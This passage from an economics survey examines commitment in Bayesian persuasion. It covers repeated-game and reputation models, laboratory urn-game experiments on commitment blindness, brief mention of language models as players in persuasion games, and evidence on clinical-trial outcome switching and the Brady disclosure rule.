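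Inaccurate reviews lower the seller's payoff further, because customers then punish honest sellers too. If a review is right with probability *r*, a bad review has to lower the seller's payoff by 1/*r* to deter lies, and a good product still gets a bad review with probability 1 − *r*. His average payoff falls to (2*r* − 1)/(3*r*), which is about 0.30 when reviews are 90 percent accurate and 0.22 when they are 75 percent accurate. A longer record does not solve the problem, because each customer cares only about her own purchase and believes the seller only if lying to her in particular would lower his payoff enough.

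Best and Quigley's general result is that, except in knife-edge cases, a patient sender with state-independent preferences reaches the full-commitment payoff if and only if receivers learn past states without error and the best policy assigns a single message to each state. A patient credit agency could get its full 5 if lenders learned afterwards who was able to repay, because its best policy reveals who can repay. The seller gets less than his full-commitment payoff because his best policy randomizes.

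### Showing customers more, or less

The seller could make his randomization visible after the fact. Best and Quigley suggest that he shake a coin in a cup at the start of each period and look at it without showing the customer. His policy is to recommend a bad product only if the coin shows heads. After the customer has decided, she lifts the cup and records the result with her review. Later customers can then tell whether the recommendation followed the policy, and they punish the seller only if it didn't. If reviews are accurate, a patient seller gets his full-commitment payoff.

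The seller can also benefit when customers know less. Suppose a website hides individual reviews and shows only whether the seller's rating is good or bad. A good rating lasts for a long series of sales, after which the website checks how many of the recommended products turned out badly. If the number is within a set limit, he starts another series with a good rating; otherwise, he gets a bad rating for a fixed period, during which customers ignore him.

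A patient seller then stays close to the permitted rate and seldom fails the check. At some points in the series he will recommend anything, because he can lie again and still pass. A customer who saw the full record would know this and ignore him, but one who sees only the rating doesn't know how close the next check is. She therefore responds to his average behaviour, and on average his advice is worth following.

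| What later customers see | Seller's average payoff per 100 customers, accurate reviews | Same, reviews 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| All recommendations and reviews | 33 | 30 |
| All recommendations, reviews and coin tosses | 67 | 65 |
| Only the website's rating | Close to 67 | Close to 67 |
| Full commitment | 67 | 67 |

The published version, *Persuasion for the long run* (Best and Quigley, 2024), strengthens the result by showing that, with suitable summary statistics, the sender can reach the full-commitment payoff without any costly punishment. Whether customers benefit depends on the website's limit on bad recommendations. A strict limit forces the seller to be nearly honest, while a limit that allows almost half of the recommendations to turn out badly leaves customers with almost no benefit.

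The website needs the reviews as well as a count of recommendations. Best and Quigley consider a seller who may recommend two-thirds of the products in a series, where nobody checks which ones he recommends. If he is at all impatient, he recommends the first products until he has used up his allowance, so customers ignore him. A university that assigns all its grades at once does not face this problem.

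Two models appear to conflict over whether a receiver who sees only messages can discipline a sender with state-independent preferences. In Jain's model she can, by checking message frequencies over time. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022) find that such a sender gains nothing from repetition. The models' different equilibrium requirements may explain the conflict. Jain's equilibria are approximate, so the sender may pass up small gains, and a very patient sender gains little from using up a message allowance early. In Kuvalekar and colleagues' model, the sender takes every gain, however small.

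### A reputation for limited dishonesty

So far, everyone has known that the seller is purely self-interested. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) adds a small chance that he is a type who instead follows a fixed policy whatever the incentives. Suppose this type recommends every good product and 45 percent of the bad ones. The seller's *reputation* is the probability that customers assign to his being this type. As before, customers see all past messages and states.

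An ordinary seller can now gain by imitating the fixed type. If he is patient enough, he earns at least about 0.63 per period in every equilibrium, which is what the fixed type would earn if customers knew that type's policy. The closer that policy is to the ideal rate of 50 percent, the closer this guarantee comes to the full-commitment payoff of 0.67. Without the fixed type, he could not earn more than 1/3.

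The improvement comes from a way of keeping the seller indifferent that loses fewer sales. Admitting that a product is bad raises his reputation, and recommending it lowers it. Mathevet and colleagues show that, over a middle range of reputations, the resulting difference in his future payoffs offsets the gain from a sale. Customers keep following his advice after a lie, so this punishment loses no sales. When his reputation is low, they still have to punish him in ways that lose sales. When it is very high, he recommends every bad product and customers still believe him.

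This kind of commitment is temporary. An ordinary seller recommends bad products more often than the fixed type does, so his reputation tends to fall and he eventually loses it. A patient seller can still do well, because the decline is slow and most of the payoffs he cares about come before his reputation is gone.

For any given level of patience, imitating a type whose policy is too close to the ideal barely helps the seller unless his reputation is already extremely high. To keep his customers' trust, he must then lie at almost the same rate as the fixed type. His record therefore hardly distinguishes him from that type, so honesty does little for his reputation, and his payoff is again no better than 1/3.

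Luo and Wolitzky (2024), in *Marginal Reputation*, study the case where later receivers see past messages but never learn the past states. Judges who know only that a prosecutor says "guilty" 60 percent of the time cannot tell whether he follows his policy or picks defendants at random. They show that a patient sender can still secure the full-commitment payoff if the policy that yields it is strictly better for him than any other with the same message frequencies, and if receivers think he might be bound to it.

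The prosecutor is indifferent between such policies, so he fails this test. He passes it if he slightly dislikes calling an innocent person guilty, because he then uses his "guilty" messages on the guilty first, and then on as many innocent people as he needs to reach 60. Luo and Wolitzky prove that a small lying cost of this kind supports a wide class of policies, including all those that assign one message to each state and some that randomize, like his.

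### Penalties for misreporting

In a one-off encounter, a lying cost has to do more than break a tie between lying and telling the truth. *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Messages* (Nguyen and Tan, 2019) studies a sender who designs a test in public, sees the result privately, and then sends a report whose cost depends on the result. It gives conditions under which she reveals every result, so that her lack of commitment matters only through the cost of communicating.

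Suppose the prosecutor runs his usual investigation but loses *c* if he reports "guilty" after it returned "innocent". If the judge convicts after every "guilty" report, a misreport gains him a conviction, which is worth 1 to him. He therefore reports honestly if *c* is at least 1, and wins 60 cases out of 100, the same as under full commitment.

If *c* is below 1, the judge cannot always believe him, because he would then misreport every "innocent" result. At best, she convicts with probability *c* after a "guilty" report, which leaves him no reason to misreport. She is willing to do this because his policy makes her indifferent between the two verdicts. He then wins 60*c* cases, or 30 if the penalty is half the value of a conviction. If only one misreport in ten is discovered, the penalty for being caught must be worth ten convictions to have the full effect.

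To support the full-commitment policy, the penalty must also apply only to departures from the policy, not to the false accusations that the policy allows. A large penalty for calling any innocent person guilty, even when the investigation had returned "guilty", would make the prosecutor completely truthful. He would then win 30 cases instead of 60, and the judge would be right every time.

In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) study a cost with this property. Their sender is a platform that gives a customer probabilistic forecasts and incurs a cost that rises with the forecasts' distance from the truth. A 50 percent forecast incurs no cost if half of the cases that receive it turn out as described. When the cost is high enough, the platform can get its full-commitment payoff. When the cost is low, its forecasts are further apart and the customer responds to them less. Guo and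 Shmaya also show that the platform has an optimal equilibrium with two forecasts, both accurate on average.

Suppose the prosecutor tells the judge that a defendant is "50 percent likely to be guilty" in 60 cases and "certainly innocent" in the other 40. Each forecast carries a lying cost of *k* times the gap between the stated probability and the true share of guilty people among those who receive it. Both forecasts are accurate, so his lying cost is zero. If he gave the 50 percent forecast to all 100 defendants, only 30 percent of them would be guilty. He would gain 40 convictions, but the gap of 0.2 would raise his lying cost to 100 × 0.2 × *k* = 20*k*. To deter him, *k* must therefore be at least 2, and the same threshold deters him from adding even one innocent defendant to the original 60.

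At *k* = 1.5, he can still persuade the judge and win 45 cases by raising the forecast to two-thirds and giving it to 30 guilty and 15 innocent defendants. Each further innocent defendant would raise his lying cost by 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, which cancels the gain. At *k* = 1, he has to identify the guilty exactly and wins 30 cases.

These figures depend on the cost rising in proportion to the gap. If it rose with the square of the gap, no value of *k* would keep the prosecutor exactly to the policy he announced, because the cost of a small departure would be almost zero.

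## Laboratory experiments on commitment

The models above assume that a sender sees what she can gain from a binding policy, and that a receiver applies Bayes' rule to the policy she announces. Experimenters can test both assumptions in the laboratory, where they control the payoffs and the sender's credibility. In most earlier communication experiments, the sender could not commit. A review by Fréchette and colleagues reports that in cheap-talk experiments, senders tend to reveal more than theory predicts and receivers trust them too much. When evidence is verifiable, senders reveal less than predicted, partly because receivers are not suspicious enough of silence. In their own experiment, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego varied both the sender's credibility χ and the verifiability of messages.

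### The urn game

Each round starts with a random draw of one ball from an urn containing one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the ball's colour correctly. The sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red, whatever the ball's actual colour. The sender is in the prosecutor's position, with red balls in place of guilty defendants and a prior of one third instead of 0.3.

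A round has three stages:

1. *Commitment.* Before learning the colour, the sender announces a signaling policy. She moves one slider for each colour to set the chances of the three possible messages: "red", "blue" and an empty message.
2. *Revision.* The sender learns the colour and can privately change the part of the policy that applies to it.
3. *Guessing.* The receiver sees the announced policy but not the revision, and enters a guess for each message that might arrive.

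The experimenters set χ, the chance that the message comes from the announced policy, at 0.2, 0.8 or 1, and left out the revision stage when χ was 1. In half of the treatments, the sender could send any message for any ball. In the other half, messages were verifiable, meaning the software only let the sender report the ball's true color or send the empty message.

The 384 subjects were all undergraduates at New York University. Each took part in one of the six treatments and remained a sender or receiver throughout. They played 25 paid rounds, with random rematching and full feedback after each. The analysis uses the last ten rounds, after subjects had time to learn the game.

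### Opposite predictions

Consider 30 draws, 10 red and 20 blue. With full commitment and unverifiable messages, the sender does best by saying "red" for all the red balls and for 10 of the blue ones. The receiver then guesses red 20 times and is right in 10 of them. With verifiable messages, the sender can get the same guesses by sending the empty message for those 20 balls and "blue" for the other 10. In theory, the receiver therefore learns the same amount under both rules.

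Without commitment, the sender conveys no information when messages are unverifiable and, because of unraveling, reveals everything when they are verifiable. Commitment should therefore increase the information conveyed when messages are unverifiable and reduce it when they are verifiable. At χ = 0.2, the sender has too little credibility to change either outcome.

To measure information, the experimenters use the correlation between the state and the receiver's action. It is 1 if the guess always matches the colour and 0 if the guess is unrelated to it. With two colours and two guesses, it equals

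(*a* × *d* − *b* × *c*) / √(red balls × blue balls × red guesses × blue guesses)

where *a* is the number of red balls guessed red, *b* red balls guessed blue, *c* blue balls guessed red and *d* blue balls guessed blue. For the best policy under full commitment, this is (10 × 10 − 0 × 10)/√(10 × 20 × 20 × 10) = 0.5.

Receivers make mistakes, which would lower this figure even if the sender had been perfectly clear. The main results therefore use the guesses that a receiver following Bayes' rule would have made, instead of the actual guesses. This measures the information in senders' messages, whether or not receivers used it.

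| Messages | | χ = 0.2 | χ = 0.8 | χ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | Predicted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable | Observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Verifiable | Predicted | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable | Observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The observed figures in both rows move in the predicted direction. A general tendency, such as senders taking more care when their announcements matter more, would not easily explain this, because the same change in χ had opposite effects under the two rules.

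The effects were smaller than predicted, especially with verifiable messages. Going from χ = 0.2 to full commitment produced 68 percent of the predicted rise when messages were unverifiable, but only 26 percent of the predicted fall when they were verifiable. Most of that fall was predicted to occur between χ = 0.2 and χ = 0.8, but the observed drop over that range, from 0.90 to 0.85, was not statistically significant.

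### Breaking the announced policy

At χ = 0.8, the same sender first announces a policy and then has a chance to abandon it. The next table compares how informative the announced and revised policies are. The predictions for announced policies follow from the equilibrium strategies that Fréchette and colleagues derive.

| Messages | Announced policy, predicted | Announced policy, observed | Revised policy, predicted | Revised policy, observed |
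|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Verifiable | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.99 |

With unverifiable messages, senders who learned that the ball was blue replaced "blue" with "red", as the uncommitted prosecutor would, so their messages carried almost no information. With verifiable messages, senders also departed from their announced plans, but this made their messages more informative. Senders who had planned to send the empty message for a red ball now showed that it was red, and those who had planned to reveal a blue ball now sent the empty message.

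Each sender revised her policy only for the colour drawn, so the experimenters filled in the other half with the session average. The revised figures are close to the predictions. Most of the departures from theory arose at the commitment stage, where the sender had to plan for both colours at once.

Receivers allowed for this temptation by relying less on the announced policy when it was less likely to bind. At χ = 1, they guessed red much more often after a "red" message if the policy implied that the message was probably true than if it made the message unreliable. At χ = 0.2, the announced policy had only a one in five chance of producing the message, and receivers' guesses hardly depended on it. With verifiable messages, they treated the empty message in the same way.

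### Unequal information under full commitment

At χ = 1, the sender cannot revise anything, and theory predicts a correlation of 0.50 whether or not messages are verifiable. The observed correlation was 0.77 with verifiable messages and 0.34 with unverifiable ones when calculated with ideal guesses by receivers, and 0.68 and 0.22 when calculated with their actual guesses.

Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to *commitment blindness*, in which a sender announces the policy she would choose if she could not commit. When messages are unverifiable, she announces that she will say "red" for every ball, so the receiver learns nothing. When messages are verifiable, she announces that she will show every red ball and send the empty message for every blue one, so the receiver learns every ball's color. The mistake therefore reduces information in the first case and increases it in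 the second.

Under full commitment, experimenters cannot observe what a sender would have done without it. They therefore looked for commitment blindness in the χ = 0.8 treatments, using an algorithm that sorted pairs of announced and revised policies into four groups.

| Sender's behaviour at χ = 0.8 | Unverifiable: share of policies | Correlation | Verifiable: share of policies | Correlation |
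|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the theory | 46% | 0.51 | 23% | 0.57 |
| Consistent with commitment blindness | 30% | 0.01 | 33% | 0.94 |
| Consistent with mild aversion to lying | 9% | 0.64 | 22% | 0.93 |
| Other | 15% | 0.20 | 22% | 0.89 |

The typical sender stayed in one group more than 80 percent of the time, so the groups mostly reflect differences between people. In the last row, the unverifiable policies follow no clear pattern. The verifiable policies in that row come from senders who revised as predicted but had announced more information than was in their interest.

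The "blind" policy hurts the sender when messages are unverifiable. A receiver who believes the sender's announcement that she will call every ball red has no reason to guess red. If the sender announced that she would always tell the truth, she could expect to win a third of the rounds.

### Other explanations for the gap

An aversion to lying would make senders more truthful, so with unverifiable messages it would raise the correlation above 0.50. The observed correlation is below 0.50. Some senders may well dislike lying, but they narrow the gap between the observed correlation and 0.50.

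Senders can also appear honest because they expect the truth to be more persuasive. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive*, had senders record true and false video messages about news events. The senders mistakenly expected their true messages to be more believable. When their task was to persuade, most told the truth even if they had an incentive to lie. When persuasion was not their task, most lied if they had an incentive to. Some of the truthful senders in the urn game may likewise have misjudged what would persuade the receiver.

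A more serious alternative explanation is that receivers do not follow Bayes' rule. The main figures use ideal guesses, so receivers' mistakes cannot affect them directly, but senders might have adapted to those mistakes. For example, if receivers especially distrusted the empty message, a sender of verifiable messages would have to reveal more. The data do not show such distrust. At full commitment, receivers responded to the empty message when messages were verifiable much as they responded to "red" when messages were unverifiable.

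The experimenters also estimated how a typical receiver responds to each message and calculated the sender's best policy against that receiver. This policy would produce a correlation of 0.60 with unverifiable messages and 0.75 with verifiable ones, which accounts for only 35 percent of the gap. Receivers' behavior also doesn't explain why senders revealed less than theory predicts when messages were unverifiable, since the best policy against these receivers was to reveal more than predicted.

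Receivers' behavior explains why senders do better with a more honest policy. *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports an extra treatment with full commitment and only two messages, "red" and "blue". Receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when the posterior was at least one half, and 11 percent of the time when it was lower. They also responded to the word itself. At posteriors of one half or more, they guessed red 62 percent of the time if the message was "red" but only 38 percent if it was "blue".

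Most receivers seemed to have a personal threshold, guessing red whenever the posterior was above it. Almost nine in ten made more than 80 percent of their guesses in line with such a threshold, but only a quarter had one within five percentage points of what Bayes' rule implied for the same data. Some needed more evidence than they should have, and others less. A policy that in theory leaves the receiver exactly indifferent therefore fails to persuade many actual receivers. In the three-message game, the sender's best policy against typical receivers was to tell the truth about roughly 63 percent of blue balls instead of half. This still hid some information, and earned the sender more than full honesty did.

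Fréchette and colleagues also consider whether senders cared about the receiver's earnings. A sender who calls every ball red earns the least she can, while the receiver can expect $1.33 by guessing blue. A more informative policy would raise both payoffs, so generosity does not explain her choice.

### How strong the case for commitment blindness is

The results of experiments with unverifiable messages depend partly on the measure of informativeness. Suppose a sender calls all 10 red balls and 10 of 20 blue balls "red". If the sender calls one more blue ball "red", the receiver's posterior probability of red after that message falls from 50 to 48 percent. The message is almost as informative as before, but a perfect Bayesian now always guesses blue, so the correlation between the ball's color and the guess drops from 0.5 to 0.

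A smoother measure is the average posterior probability of red when the ball is red minus the average when it is blue. At full commitment, theory predicts 0.25 under both rules. Fréchette and colleagues observed 0.30 with unverifiable messages and 0.69 with verifiable ones. The gap between the rules is still large by this measure, but it comes entirely from senders who reveal far more than predicted when messages are verifiable. The average sender of unverifiable messages reveals slightly more than predicted.

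The excess with verifiable messages could also reflect senders adapting to how receivers actually behaved, since the observed correlation of 0.77 is close to the 0.75 that would have been most profitable against them. The averages alone therefore do not establish commitment blindness. The strongest evidence for it is that 30 percent of policies at χ = 0.8 announced "red" for every ball, which is not a good policy under any plausible response by receivers.

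The experimenters also fitted a statistical model in which both players make mistakes, but are less likely to make those that reduce their payoff more. It reproduced 70 to 80 percent of the gap. However, the senders in the model choose among four representative policies taken from the data for each treatment, so some of the difference the model is meant to explain is already built into it.

The experiment also does not show why some senders behave this way. They may misunderstand what it means to be bound, or hold wrong beliefs about receivers. They may also decide what they would want to send once they knew the colour, and copy that into the announcement.

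Difficulty probably plays some part. When the experimenters removed the empty message from the unverifiable game, the correlation at full commitment rose from 0.34 to 0.41, and the share of policies in the groups closest to the best response rose from 44 to 63.5 percent.

They tested the role of difficulty in another treatment by making receivers harder to persuade. A correct guess of red now earned the receiver only 67 cents, so she needed a posterior of at least 75 percent to choose it. The sender's task was no more complicated than before, but theory predicts a more honest policy. On the smoother measure, information rose from 0.30 to 0.42, short of the predicted 0.63. Senders therefore understood the game well enough to respond partly to the change in receivers' incentives.

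### Experiments that give every sender full commitment

Quyen Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, replaced the sliders with cards and envelopes. The sender has two red cards and three blue ones, and puts each in its own red or blue envelope. A computer picks one envelope at random. The receiver sees how the sender filled the envelopes and the colour of the one selected, then guesses the colour of the card inside. As in the urn game, the receiver wants to guess correctly and the sender wants her to guess red.

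If the sender puts both red cards and two blue ones in red envelopes, a red envelope leaves the receiver exactly indifferent. In theory, she guesses red four times in five if she resolves every tie in his favour. Lu (2017) notes in *Discussion of "Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory"* that receivers in practice guessed red only about 60 percent of the time when the two colours were equally likely, so the sender would win about 48 percent of rounds with this arrangement. With only one blue card among the red envelopes, a red envelope holds a red card two times in three, and the sender can expect to win 60 percent of rounds.

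Senders needed practice to find this arrangement. In pilot sessions with six strategies and 16 paid rounds, their choices looked random. Nguyen then cut the number of strategies to four, extended the game to 80 paid rounds and showed senders the average past payoff of each strategy. The share of senders choosing the best strategy rose to about 70 percent by the end, and receivers behaved as predicted in 91 percent of rounds.

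These changes were made together, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of feedback, practice and a shorter menu. About half of the senders settled on the best strategy, a quarter on a different one and a quarter on none. Lu also points out that a sender might have tried the best strategy, been unlucky and settled on another with a higher observed average. The urn game lasted only 25 rounds, so some of its commitment-blind senders might have improved with more experience.

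A short menu also helped in one treatment of *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021). A box holds three red balls and seven blue ones, which gives the prosecutor's prior of 0.3. The sender chooses a detector that always reports the true colour, one that also reports "red" for a fifth of blue balls, or one that reports nothing. If the receiver follows the reports, the sender wins 30, 44 and 0 percent of rounds with these detectors, respectively. Senders strongly preferred the noisy detector, and receivers followed its reports. This shows that people can recognise a profitable mixture of truth and noise, but with the menu, senders did not have to design it themselves.

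In a second treatment, another sender who wanted the receiver to guess blue could respond with a second detector. In theory, this threat should make the first sender reveal everything. The receiver learned more than from one sender, but much less than everything, and most of the improvement came from the second sender's reports. The first sender earned about the same from the accurate detector as from the noisy one, because neither of the other players reliably punished him for hiding information.

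Au and Li (2018) removed another difficulty by having senders choose the receiver's posteriors directly, so that receivers do not have to apply Bayes' rule. Receivers were still less responsive than theory predicts. According to Wu and Ye, Au and Li explain this by reciprocity: a receiver who thinks the sender has told her too little regards him as unkind and punishes him by ignoring his advice. This matters for the theory because the prosecutor's policy gives the judge no benefit, and a judge who resented that could acquit without making herself worse off. Eliaz and Eilat model receivers of this kind in *Lost in Persuasion* and find that the sender may then do best to reveal everything.

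In *Incentives or Persuasion?* (Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov, 2019), principals could influence an agent by offering money or by designing the agent's information. The two methods are parallel in theory, but principals did better with information, and agents were more demanding when the offer was in money. The principals' information policies were on average close to the theory's predictions, though Fréchette and colleagues note that the design built some of the equilibrium behaviour into the task.

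Ziegler (2023), in *Persuading an audience*, tested whether people follow incentive-compatible recommendations, which are those that theory says they should follow. Two receivers each decide whether to invest, and each one's profit depends on the state and the other's choice. When a computer played the sender, receivers followed 78 to 90 percent of these recommendations. They followed the advice less often, but still in 66 percent of periods, when the policy recommended investing so often that they should have ignored it.

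When people took over as senders, their median choice was the theoretically optimal policy for a selfish sender. Those who departed from it tended to ask for too much, because they underestimated how strongly receivers would react. This is the opposite of the excessive honesty that experimenters often find in cheap talk.

*Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which a researcher seeks approval from an evaluator. The researcher may be able to use private information to select a favourable sample, and he cannot commit to refrain. In theory, this ability sometimes hurts him, because the evaluator expects manipulation and discounts his results. In the laboratory, researchers always gained from it, and evaluators' behaviour departed significantly from the predictions. Senders have less reason to seek commitment if receivers discount too little the messages sent without it.

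### Language models as players

Researchers have also begun to run persuasion games with language models as the players. *Information Bargaining* (2025) varies which player commits first. In one version, the sender commits to a signaling policy and the receiver decides how to respond. In the other, the receiver first announces that it will ignore the sender's messages unless the policy gives it at least a certain payoff. This gives the receiver some bargaining power, because the sender gains nothing from messages the receiver ignores.

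Other work takes the sender's commitment as given. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses the theory of Bayesian persuasion to build a benchmark for opinion change. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) starts from the same theory but aims to simulate how people decide, including where they depart from the best response.

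In this kind of game, a model's commitment comes from its instructions and the rules, just as a student's commitment in the urn game comes from the software. The model's training data may also include the prosecutor example, so a good policy could reflect recall of the theory. Simulated receivers help predict human behaviour only if they reproduce human errors, such as the personal thresholds in the urn game.

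### What student subjects and short games cannot show

Subjects in the urn game earned about $37 each for a 100-minute session, and Nguyen's subjects were undergraduates at the University of Arizona. A bank or ministry designing a disclosure policy can hire specialists and spend months on it. Commitment blindness might be much rarer in such institutions, or it might persist because the people who announce the policy are not the ones who understand it. The experiments do not measure how common it is outside the laboratory.

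The experiments also supply the conditions that are hardest to arrange in practice. In the urn game, the receiver sees the exact policy on a screen, knows the value of χ and can rely on the software to apply it. Outside the laboratory, receivers often have to guess all three. Random rematching removes the reputational concerns that might otherwise keep a sender honest, and the sender never has to decide whether to give something up in exchange for commitment. The results therefore concern how people use credibility once they have it, not how a sender could acquire it.

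Senders may also have felt freer to break their announcements than they would elsewhere, because the instructions called the revision stage an "update" and changing the policy was an ordinary move in the game. Grubiak's *Promises, image concerns, and excuses* found, in an experiment on non-binding promises, that people mostly kept their word when they would undeniably have been responsible for breaking it. When a plausible excuse was available, a significant number broke it, although cooperation remained higher than when subjects could not communicate. An official who has publicly promised to follow a disclosure policy may therefore be more reluctant to abandon it than a student in a laboratory, especially if nobody else could take the blame.

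## The record of real institutions that announce disclosure rules

In the urn game, software carried out the announced policy. Outside the laboratory, a law, a contract or an observer has to hold the sender to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow list five settings where they consider full commitment a reasonable approximation.

| Setting | Their examples | What binds the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | A prosecutor who has to disclose evidence favourable to the accused | The law |
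| Grading and scoring rules | Coarse school grades, a rating agency's hospital scores | A rule fixed in advance |
| Fixed procedures in organizations | Performance reviews, tenure reviews | Contracts or reputation |
| Registered or commissioned studies | Clinical trials, tobacco companies' studies of smoking | A public design and results that others can verify later |
| Tests held in public | Soft-drink taste tests, trial versions of software | The receiver sees the test and its result |

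Public tests require the least trust. In the other settings, the sender has to keep to a rule or somebody has to enforce it.

The disclosure law only has to force the prosecutor to reveal evidence that favors the defendant, because he will gladly show any evidence of guilt. Kamenica and Gentzkow add that the law makes it more important for him to control what evidence comes into existence. If an unexpected witness clears the defendant, the prosecutor has to report that too.

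### The dispute over the assumption

Kamenica regards full commitment as the closer description of most real institutions, but his justification varies from case to case. In some cases the sender makes no report, as when the signaling policy is a pattern of police patrols. Suppose 20 officers patrol 100 miles of road, one mile each. A driver gains $30 from speeding on a mile and pays $100 if caught. If the officers spread out at random over all 100 miles, the expected fine is $20 a mile and drivers speed everywhere. If they always patrol the same 20 miles, drivers speed on the other 80. If they rotate at random among the same 66 miles, the expected fine there is just over $30 a mile, and drivers speed only on the other 34.

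Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, questions theorists' heavy reliance on models that assume commitment. Google Scholar results for "Bayesian persuasion" rose from almost none in 2012 to nearly as many as for "costly signaling" in 2021, and Little suspects that commitment has become the most common approach in applied theory papers on persuasion. But almost all papers that use it are theoretical, while the older approaches also appear in empirical work.

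Little accepts the commitment assumption for a media owner who sets general guidance on how far an outlet may criticise the government, or for someone who commissions a study that the audience will see whatever it finds. It is much less plausible for politicians in a campaign, who will exaggerate if that wins votes. Little's main complaint is that commitment models have not produced a simple insight that researchers can apply widely. A proof that reputation could imitate commitment also does not show that commitment explains persuasion in practice.

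This dispute is mostly about which models are useful. Whether institutions keep their announced rules is a separate, empirical question, and researchers have studied it closely for clinical trials and criminal prosecutions.

### Registered and published outcomes in clinical trials

A trial's primary outcome is the measurement meant to show whether the treatment worked. Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required researchers to register a trial, including its primary outcome, before enrolling anyone. Thousands of journals say they follow this policy.

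Registration is meant to prevent *outcome switching*, in which researchers measure several things and present whichever came out best. If a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, its chance of appearing to work on at least one of five independent outcomes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

Journals publish many studies that depart from their registered design, although Kamenica and Gentzkow write that such a departure makes a study invalid. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 articles that had compared planned primary outcomes with published ones, covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimated that between 29 and 37 percent of studies had at least one discrepancy in their primary outcomes. For secondary outcomes, the estimate was 50 to 75 percent, based on 1,436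 studies. In one case, the researchers registered visual acuity at six months but published the share of patients who became short-sighted within three years.

That review covered articles published up to December 2019, and more recent studies report broadly similar figures. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 gastroenterology and hepatology trials, or 27 percent. In 32 of these trials, the researchers had changed when they measured the outcome. In 21 they had dropped a registered primary outcome, and in 13 they had promoted a secondary one. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* compared 102 registered outcomes from trials early in the pandemic with the versions in preprints and journal articles. It found 45 discrepancies (44 percent), none of which the researchers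 justified.

A discrepancy does not always break a commitment, because researchers may change a plan for good reasons and disclose the change. Of the 89 articles in the 2023 review, 57 did not report whether any of the studies had disclosed their changes, so the pooled figure does not measure how often researchers changed plans secretly.

Discrepancy rates also miss registrations that were too late or too vague to bind anyone. *Registration and primary outcome reporting in behavioral health trials* examined 136 trials whose protocols appeared in one journal between 2011 and 2015, and found that researchers had registered only 68 before the trials began. In the COVID-19 study, researchers specified both the method and timing of measurement for only 71 of 162 registered primary outcomes, compared with 58 of 69 in journal articles. A researcher who registers only "pain" can later choose the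 pain scale and the week of measurement without contradicting the registry.

Anyone can detect a switch by comparing the registry with the paper, but detection often has no consequences. The 2023 review found only one article whose authors had tried to get discrepancies corrected. They checked every trial that five journals published over six weeks and sent the editors 58 letters. In a later experiment, sending peer reviewers information about a study's registration did not reduce discrepancies. The gastroenterology study found no significant difference between higher-ranked and lower-ranked journals.

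### Laws that require trial results

A 2007 US law and later regulations require sponsors to register certain drug, biological and device trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Sponsors must also post summary results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) explains. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025) notes that the registry held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, and that the requirements do not apply to most of them. Phase 1 drug trials and behavioural studies, for example, are exempt.

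The clearest improvement was in trials that supported US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs between 2005 and 2014. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials that the law covered with earlier ones.

| | Before the law | Under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 65 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Results posted in the registry | 10 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
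| Positive trials left unpublished or published misleadingly | 0 of 72 | 0 of 35 |
| Other trials left unpublished or published misleadingly | 17 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

The last two rows help distinguish strategy from carelessness. Carelessness would affect good and bad results alike, but before the law, all 17 unpublished or misleadingly published trials lacked a positive result. This is what the theory predicts for a sender who can withhold evidence. The later improvement in that row is based on only six trials, so it could be due to chance.

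These sponsors also had an unusual reason to comply, since they were asking the FDA to approve their drugs. Compliance looks worse in a broader group. *FDAAA legislation is working* (2015) found posted results for only 73 of 243 trials, or 30 percent, although the sample included trials completed before the law and trials outside its scope.

Results posted to a registry also do not always match the published paper. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) studied phase III trials published in high-impact journals between January 2016 and June 2017. In 74 percent of the trials, at least one result differed between the registry and the paper.

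According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* (2025), the FDA could not enforce the requirement to post trial results until the 2016 regulations allowed fines for sponsors who failed to do so. The neuropsychiatric sample ends in 2014, so its perfect posting record cannot be a response to that change.

### The Brady rule

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they suppress evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith. Favourable evidence includes *exculpatory* evidence, which points to innocence, and *impeachment* evidence, which undermines a prosecution witness. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the outcome.

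This duty is weaker than the one in the prosecutor model, where the prosecutor reports everything he finds. A real prosecutor must predict before trial what an appeal court will consider important. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned that the materiality test invites him "to gamble, to play the odds".

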